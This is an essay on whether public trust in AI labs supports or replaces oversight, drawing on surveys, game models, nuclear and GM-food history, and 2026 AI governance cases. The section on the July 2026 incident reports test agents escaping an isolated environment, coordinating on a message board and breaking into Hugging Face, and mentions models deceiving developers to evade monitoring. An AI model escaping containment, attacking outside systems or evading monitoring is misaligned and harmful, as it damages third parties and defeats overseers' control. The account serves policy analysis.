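The AIMS answers date from the months after GPT-4 came out, when most people had little experience of chatbots. A newer survey doesn't repeat the result for companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Asked whether AI requires regulation, respondents gave an average answer of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

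Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms clearly predicted that answer. People with high trust in the firms scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, with a margin of error of 0.16. When Lundgren and Tallberg instead predicted who would agree at all that AI needs regulation, high trust in firms raised the odds by about 30%, a statistically significant result. This is weak evidence that trust in firms increases support for regulation, and it does not show the negative link that Bullock and colleagues found.

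The surveys differ in several ways, including the countries covered and the use of the phrase "technology companies", but the policies they ask about are probably the main reason their results differ. Every policy in the AIMS questions would slow AI or stop some of it. "Regulation" can also mean safety tests or fines, and someone who admires OpenAI may see no harm in those.

Heavy users of AI show a similar pattern. The roughly 6% of people in Anthropic's survey who used AI every day both at work and in private trusted AI companies more than other people did, and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed. Their preferences in eight policy areas, such as privacy and child safety, were also almost the same as the public's. If trust in companies made people oppose oversight, these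 users should have wanted noticeably less of it.

The comparison is confounded because heavy users were disproportionately young, male, urban and educated, and they also trusted every other institution more, including the government. Their trust in the government might have offset the effect of their trust in companies, as it does in the AIMS regressions. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that heavy users are comfortable with regulation. But the finding fits the seven-country survey, and together they suggest that trusting AI companies makes people less willing to stop AI without making them less willing to have it supervised.

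### Cause and effect

All these surveys measured trust and policy views at the same time, so they can't show that one caused the other. Rules could increase trust, for example if people began to trust labs more after a government made safety tests compulsory. A survey would then find that people who valued the tests trusted the labs, even though trust hadn't led to the tests.

Trust and policy views could also share a cause. In an invented town, 100 people are enthusiastic about technology and 100 are worried about it. AI companies are trusted by 60 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the worried. Among the enthusiasts, 20% want AI slowed down, and among the worried, 70% do, whether or not they trust the companies. In the whole town, 33% of those who trust the companies want AI slowed down, compared with 53% of those who don't. A publicity campaign that raised trust in the companies would not change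 support for slowing AI.

In the AIMS data, adding perceived risk to the regression halves the coefficient of company trust for support for slowing AI and removes it for support for bans. If people trust companies because they already think AI is safe, the smaller coefficients are the right ones. If trusting a company makes its technology seem safer, trust affects policy views partly through perceived risk, and the larger coefficients are closer to the full effect. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine cause from their data. A panel study could help show whether people's trust falls before or after their policy views change.

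### Promises, test results and delegated decisions

Evidence on the other uses of trust is thinner, and much of it comes from polls about people's preferences. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Governance that relies on developers' promises therefore goes against most voters' wishes.

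Lundgren and Tallberg tested delegation less directly. They showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. A focus on safety made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while having governments write the rules added only about 3 points. Brazilians slightly preferred to have firms write them. People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government rules, but still slightly favored them.

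The advocacy group's poll makes the preference for government look much stronger, partly because respondents chose only who should write the rules and didn't have to weigh that against what the rules are for. It also covered only American voters. Across the seven countries, most people seem to care more about what rules are for than about who writes them.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 89% of American adults support making labs disclose their safety tests, but this doesn't show whether people would believe the results labs report. During a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over a new model, the same poll asked which of the two people trusted more to judge whether a model is safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Only 9% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their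 own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

The evidence above doesn't show what happens when trust changes, but an experiment on environmental policy comes closer. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own pollution or other harm. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

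If people respond to AI in the same way, voluntary commitments could weaken demand for laws without making anyone safer. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it would be easier for all of them to sign a modest pledge than for thousands of factories, but one prominent refusal would be enough to spoil the effect. A government wanting to avoid legislation might count public acceptance of such pledges as a benefit of trust, but Malhotra and colleagues describe it as a source of corporate power.

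### A game between users, developers and regulators

Formal models can show what would follow from a change in trust, under certain assumptions. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a game with three populations. Users either adopt an AI system or don't. Developers build either a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Regulators either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or do nothing. Each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator, and over time the members of each population copy those among them who are doing better.

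The table uses values from the paper. A safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it, each sale is worth 4 to the developer, and each adoption brings the regulator 4 in funding. Safety reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement reduces the regulator's by 0.5. An unsafe developer who meets an enforcing regulator loses 1.5 as a penalty, and imposing it reduces the regulator's payoff by another 0.5. The table also assumes that an unsafe system harms its user by 2. Each cell lists the payoffs of the user, the developer and the regulator, in that order.

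| Developer | Regulator | Users adopt regardless | Users adopt only if the regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2, 2.5, 3 | −2, 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | −2, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

When users adopt regardless, a regulator always does better by not enforcing. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3.5 if the developer is safe, and 4 instead of 3 if not. Once regulators stop enforcing, unsafe developers earn 4 and safe ones 3.5, so developers choose to be unsafe. Users then lose 2 if they adopt and get 0 if they don't, so they stop adopting. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because regulators have stopped imposing penalties. If unsafe systems are still slightly useful, people keep using them and the developers never improve.

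Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch only partly solves this. In some of the simulations, enforcement made developers act safely, so regulators had nobody to catch and stopped enforcing. Developers then became unsafe again, and the cycle restarted.

Discerning users change the regulator's incentives. They adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that does nothing loses its funding. It now gets 3.5 by enforcing alongside a safe developer, and 0 by doing nothing. With x as the share of users who are discerning and the rest staying away, enforcing pays when:

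4 × x > 0.5, or x > 1/8

That holds if all developers are safe. If all are unsafe, the share of discerning users, x, must exceed one seventh, because penalties cost money to impose. Developers need a larger share before they gain from being safe. They gain when 1.5 × x × z > 0.5, where z is the share of regulators who enforce, so more than a third of users must be discerning even if every regulator enforces. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, regulators never gain from it, since they bring in only 4 even when all users are discerning.

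"Trust" in this model means adopting the system, although adoption is poor evidence of trust elsewhere. Users' judgement of the regulator keeps developers behaving safely. Users never judge the developer separately, and indiscriminate adoption lets everyone else cheat. Anyone who doesn't adopt gets a payoff of 0 even if the developer is reckless, so the model also leaves out some of the people governance most needs to protect.

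### How users find out

Alalawi and colleagues assume that every user learns the regulator's reputation without effort before deciding, and that the reputation is accurate. The discerning users' power over regulators depends on these assumptions, which are strong given that more than half of Americans say they can't judge a dispute between a lab and the government over a model's safety.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, replaced this assumption with a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate or guess. If everyone follows their advice, investigating pays a commentator when:

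chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + damage from being wrong) > cost of investigating

With a 50% chance of error, a reward of 5 and damage of 1, the left side is 3. A commentator would therefore investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. When commentators reported accurately on developers, users could avoid unsafe systems and developers became safe even without enforcement. Accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when commentators had little reputation to gain or lose.

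*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea that trust saves money. It defines trust as checking less often over repeated dealings with the same developer. One kind of user checks every round until she has seen three safe rounds in a row, and then checks a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, she makes an average of 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 checks, so trust saves her slightly more than half the cost of checking every round.

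The danger is that everyone might stop checking. With a penalty of only 0.1, a developer earns 3.9 per round by selling an unsafe system to a user who never checks, and 3.5 by selling a safe one. A user who checks leaves after the first unsafe round, so over ten rounds the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round from that user. With these payoffs, selling safe systems earns more as long as more than about 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly.

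A vigilant minority could therefore protect everyone else, but its members have a reason to stop checking. Checking takes effort, so once developers behave well, people who never check do slightly better. In simulations where checking took a lot of effort, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and people eventually abandoned the technology. Bashir and colleagues conclude that checking has to stay easy and penalties have to exceed the cost of safety.

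These models show the consequences of particular incentives, not how real users behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play the game by Alalawi and colleagues and found that conditional trust could make the outcome worse. Language models are a doubtful substitute for the public, but the result suggests that the benefits of discerning users may depend on how the players reason.

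### Experiments on audits, disclosure and liability

Researchers don't yet seem to have run an experiment that varies an AI lab's disclosure, outside audits or legal liability and measures how much people trust the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to testing by the government. It argues that auditors have better incentives than labs if their conflicts of interest are managed, because their whole reputation depends on accurate assessments. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that audits can build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

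People also want companies to be liable for harm. In Anthropic's survey, 47% put legal liability among the three best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other option, while 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. But a person may want liability because she distrusts the companies, and may still distrust them once they are liable.

An experiment testing how the choice of evaluator affects trust in a lab could also vary whether the lab publishes its safety tests and whether it must pay for harm its models cause. Participants would be randomly assigned to eight groups and asked whether they want stricter laws. If an outside audit raised trust in the lab but cut support for stricter laws from 60% to 50%, it would have weakened demand for regulation, much as voluntary programmes did in the environmental study. If trust rose and support stayed at 60%, that would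 show people can trust a lab more without wanting less oversight. A further version could vary whether a failed audit stops the lab from releasing its model, to test the 2021 paper's claim about how much consequences matter.

### Does trust in labs help governance or replace it?

Public trust in labs may help governance, because if people believe what a lab reports and accept its promises, officials can spend their time elsewhere. Trust also affects whether labs have reason to publish test results. A lab hurts itself by publishing bad results, and it gains little from publishing good ones if nobody believes them. Some public willingness to believe labs may therefore be necessary for voluntary disclosure to continue.

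On the other reading, trust in labs substitutes for governance, and oversight requires trust in whoever checks the labs. The evidence favours this reading, though not by a wide margin. People who trust AI companies more seem less willing to slow AI down, but no less willing to have the government involved. Voters prefer required review to promises even though they have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the game with discerning users, safety depends on whether people can tell a working regulator from an idle one. The strongest argument for trusting labs directly is that monitoring then takes less effort, but in the repeated game this benefit disappears if too many people stop checking.

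Oversight would therefore suffer less if people lost trust in labs than if they lost trust in a competent inspector. Losing trust in labs might even help oversight by increasing support for rules. But if people trusted inspectors instead, that trust could also be misplaced, since a lab could capture the inspector.

Researchers can adapt survey questions that relate trust to policy for use with AI developers. The questions should name the lab and cover slowing AI, inspecting labs and accepting their promises separately, because trust may affect each differently. They should also cover trust in the inspector, so that researchers can compare its effects with those of trust in the lab. The AIMS index of company trust should be split up, since someone could trust a lab's motives and still doubt that anyone can control every future version of an AI. Estimating the effect of a change in trust also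 requires a panel study or an experiment.

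## Cases: governing distrusted industries, and AI since 2023

If governing an industry depends on the public trusting its companies, governance should go badly where that trust is low. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food are a rough test of this, because many people distrusted both for decades and governments had to regulate them anyway. Frontier AI has been in a similar position since at least 2023. Governments regulating such an industry can rely on the public's trust in the companies, on its trust in someone who checks them, or on legal force. Distrust may also help, because it makes voters demand rules.

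### Nuclear power

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news reports about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would affect their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news that raised trust much was that an outside board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal authority to shut the plant down.

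Slovic thought that accidents and lies affect trust more than good management does because people notice them, while good management mostly consists of uneventful days. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust a company, they avoid the contact that might change their minds. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance.

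Later researchers narrowed the claim. The students had only predicted their reactions, and nobody had matched the good and bad reports for size. Bad news may also have fitted what many of them already believed about nuclear power. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined this in Britain in 2004 and found that bad news about GM food again had more effect overall, but people with firm views for or against it interpreted the reports to suit those views. In 2005, Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry was weaker when the information was less specific and when people saw less danger to life or health.

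Slovic's claim is therefore most likely to hold for a serious, well-documented failure at an AI lab, and less likely for a vague report of sloppy management. Researchers could use his method for AI developers if they named the lab and paired each bad event with a good one of similar importance. They would still need a panel study to find out whether people react to real events the way they say they would.

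Distrust did obstruct the US Department of Energy's programme for disposing of high-level radioactive waste. Slovic, Flynn and Layman studied the opposition to it in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*. People had feared radioactivity since its discovery, and nuclear weapons had made that fear worse. Military weapons plants then mishandled their waste, which helped create a deep distrust that nobody could remove quickly. The developer was itself part of the government, so people who distrusted the developer couldn't simply rely on the government to control it.

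But unlike an inspector, the department needed the public to give it a place to put the waste. Low trust can stop a developer from getting permission to build something new, even if it doesn't stop a regulator from inspecting what already exists. AI companies are in a similar position when they want to build data centres, which most of Annenberg's respondents opposed in their own area.

In Britain, nuclear plants have operated for decades without much public trust. The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) summarizes a workshop at which Pidgeon said that surveys consistently find the British public distrusts nuclear power and favours strong regulation. He called one common attitude "reluctant acceptance". This acceptance seems to depend more on rules and inspectors than on trust in the companies, though people can want strong regulation without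 trusting the regulator they have.

A regulator can also lose trust by being too close to the industry. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies after critics complained that the commission favoured the industry.

### Genetically modified food

People who trust the regulators of GM food are more likely to accept it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, used three sets of British survey data to examine whether trust or acceptance comes first. On the "causal chain" account, trust in regulators makes GM food seem safer, which leads people to accept it. On the "associationist" account, people start with a general feeling for or against GM food, and both their trust in regulators and their view of the food's safety reflect that feeling.

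The two accounts predict different patterns, which a partial correlation can reveal. This is the correlation between x and y among people who are alike on z:

partial correlation = (rₓᵧ − rₓ𝓏 × rᵧ𝓏) ÷ √((1 − rₓ𝓏²) × (1 − rᵧ𝓏²))

Suppose trust correlates at 0.40 with seeing GM food as safe and at 0.60 with accepting it, while perceived safety and acceptance correlate at 0.65. If trust increases acceptance only by making the food seem safer, trust and acceptance should be uncorrelated among people who think the food equally safe. With these invented figures, their correlation is still 0.49. If acceptance instead shapes both trust and perceived safety, those two should be uncorrelated among people who accept the food equally, and their correlation does fall to 0.02. These figures would support the associationist account.

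Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey data also suggested that trust in regulation was more an expression of how acceptable people found GM food than a cause of it. This challenges the hope of winning acceptance for a technology by first building trust. It also challenges the idea that the public can rely on a trusted checker, because even trust in regulation partly reflected feelings about the food. A poll could show low trust in an AI inspector because people dislike AI, however well the inspector works. Surveys taken at one time can't show which causes which, but the study gives good reason not to assume that trust comes first.

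Distrust of regulators also predated the dispute over GM food. The STEPS Centre's *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation* describes how a series of food scares had already stripped away public trust in Europe. The regulators' assurances carried little weight when research raised questions about GM crops, so the companies were harmed partly by failures that weren't theirs.

European governments responded with more regulation. They approved almost no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2003 the EU adopted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Britain held a national debate called GM Nation?, which Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* connects with a wider shift from deference to official judgements towards scepticism about them. The STEPS Centre considers the new European rules an advance because they took more account of scientific uncertainty and social concerns.

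Here distrust seems to have produced a demand for rules, but the rules did not necessarily match the danger. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Public distrust can lead to stricter oversight even when a product is fairly safe, and a dangerous product can get too little oversight when the public is trusting.

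### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Earning public trust was one of the stated aims, but the arrangement already depended on trust in the companies, because it had no penalties and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

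Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence of compliance in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the criteria. The frontier developers OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%) did better, while Apple met 13%.

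The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had demonstrated that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a government institute test their models.

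These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what the companies did. A firm that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many only because they had no models that made either. Some promises were so vague that people could disagree about what counted as keeping them, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

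More than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm about half of what they had promised. It is also unclear how much the commitments changed, since the companies might have done many of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific and that companies publish evidence the public can verify.

Developers have weakened some of their later promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute found that four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had diluted or dropped their pledges to halt work on models that came close to certain danger levels. A company that can rewrite its own promise can keep it while doing less than the public expected.

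### What the laws require companies to prove

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". The law treats public trust as something that greater transparency can produce, and doesn't suggest that oversight requires the public to trust the companies already.

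The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, but it doesn't have to prove that a model is safe. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

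New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and copies much of California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main differences, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to receive the reports. The EU's AI Act requires more than either state law. It makes companies whose models could cause large-scale harm test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can request documents and evaluate models itself.

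| | What the company must show | Who can check | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A safety framework that it follows, and risk summaries for new models | The state emergency office reviews reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Much the same, plus its main owners | A new state office reviews reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
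| European Union | That it has tested the model and reduced serious risks | The AI Office, which can test models | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU's largest fine could be $600 million (3% of sales), which is 600 times California's fine for a single violation.

Writers disagree about how much California can verify under SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the state power to check their claims. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. That leaves the state dependent on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's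 suspicions.

ARI's description seems closer to how the law works. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 left audits out. New York's final law dropped the audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states can therefore penalize developers for breaking their promises, but neither requires outside audits.

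Low trust alone doesn't explain why these laws passed. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, Americans trusted businesses' use of AI less in 2024, when Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, than in 2025, when he signed SB 53. If distrust had driven his decisions, he should have been more willing to sign in 2024. Instead, he argued in his veto message that the bill could give people a false sense of security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies were already doing had become law. Industry acceptance may have mattered as much as public distrust.

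### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test. OpenAI then disclosed its role.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. A state official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and KQED takes this to cover OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because the test was meant to measure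 hacking ability rather than deception.

The public therefore learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or how well it had handled the problem.

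METR was a credible checker, but OpenAI had chosen the questions, so readers could not learn from METR's report whether OpenAI had ignored warnings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

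OpenAI also asked California for tougher rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, points out that the company had opposed SB 53. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, wanted rules that bound its competitors, or hoped that official checks would persuade people who no longer took its word. A loss of trust can give companies, as well as voters, a reason to want regulation.

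California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he sued under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and endangered them by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

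OpenAI disputes this account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

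The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If so, someone who relied on its voluntary disclosures knew about a third of the incidents at most. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, so legal force may have brought out information that public pressure had not.

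The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 53 undisclosed incidents, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted one for each misled customer, the total could reach billions of dollars. The state also seeks profits from the alleged violations and a binding order to change how OpenAI works, which might matter more to future safety than the fines.

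After the July incident, governance relied on OpenAI's willingness to disclose, METR's reputation, and the courts. Trust in OpenAI was the weakest substitute for inspection, since the company controlled much of what outsiders could learn. Low public trust didn't stop the state from investigating or suing. The frontier AI law was a bigger obstacle because its definition of a serious incident didn't cover this one.

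### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

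The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right. Sharing information with an evaluator could be part of a researcher's job and still break a rule about what he may share. Both accounts show that an outside check can depend heavily on a few employees. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company needed clearer rules about what evaluators may see. If the researchers' account is correct, staff who speak frankly to an evaluator risk losing their jobs, and evaluators will hear less.

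SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes concerns to one has no obvious protection under SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

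The episode is weak evidence about public trust because it concerns relations among a company, its employees and an evaluator. It is better evidence about what outside checks need, since METR can't verify a lab's claims if the lab's staff are afraid to talk to it, however much voters trust METR. Governance here relied on a working relationship that had little legal force and that the company could end.

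### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was newly prominent. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

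*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer in November 2026, made the better case that distrust affected policy. It found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups favouring stronger safety rules had done well, and it judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. But it concluded that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Any new federal law would still need President Trump's signature.

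A campaign group's record can also mislead in a year when one party wins most races. Suppose Democrats win 60% of the races in which two groups endorse candidates, and Republicans win 40%. A group that gives 80% of its endorsements to Democrats would expect to win 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of its races. A group that gives 80% to Republicans would expect to win 44%. The first group would look 12 points more successful even if no voter had thought about AI. A fair comparison would measure each group's candidates against similar candidates of the same party.

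The campaign issues also weren't quite the same as distrust of developers. Voters can object to higher electricity bills even if they believe everything OpenAI says about safety, and those who distrust every lab may still vote based on food prices. To show that distrust changed how people voted, researchers would need to have asked the same people about named labs before the campaign and later about their vote, and controlled for party and views of the economy.

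Distrust is more likely to affect policy than votes. Politicians can respond to distrust they think might lose them the next election, even if it had little influence on the last one. On this reading, distrust of AI companies has given supporters of regulation an opportunity, but it hasn't yet produced a federal law.

### How much the cases can show

None of these cases shows oversight failing simply because the public distrusted the companies. Distrust did obstruct the American plan for nuclear waste, but the developer there was a government department. The other failures had more direct causes, such as vague promises, missing audits and a narrow definition of a reportable incident. This is some evidence against the claim that governance needs trust in labs, but only from a few cases.

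These cases also came to attention because something went wrong or people argued about them. An industry where distrust slowed inspections but nobody wrote about it wouldn't appear here. None of the cases involves a developer that most people trusted, so they can't show whether oversight would have been cheaper with one, as Fukuyama's theory predicts.

Each outcome also had many causes. High building costs held back nuclear power, and trade disputes influenced European policy on GM food. The AI episodes of 2026 weren't independent of each other, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations of the same idea. The July incident led to METR's investigation and the lawsuit, and it made OpenAI's dispute with its researchers over contact with METR more consequential.

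A stronger test would track the same oversight task as trust changes. A regulator could record the staff hours it spends checking each new model, the number of company claims it has to check independently, and the length of each review. If those figures rose for one lab after trust in it fell, but not for a similar lab, that would suggest trust in the developer works as a resource. The regulator would also have to record any new evidence of misconduct, because inspectors should spend longer on a company that has misled them, whatever the public thinks of it.
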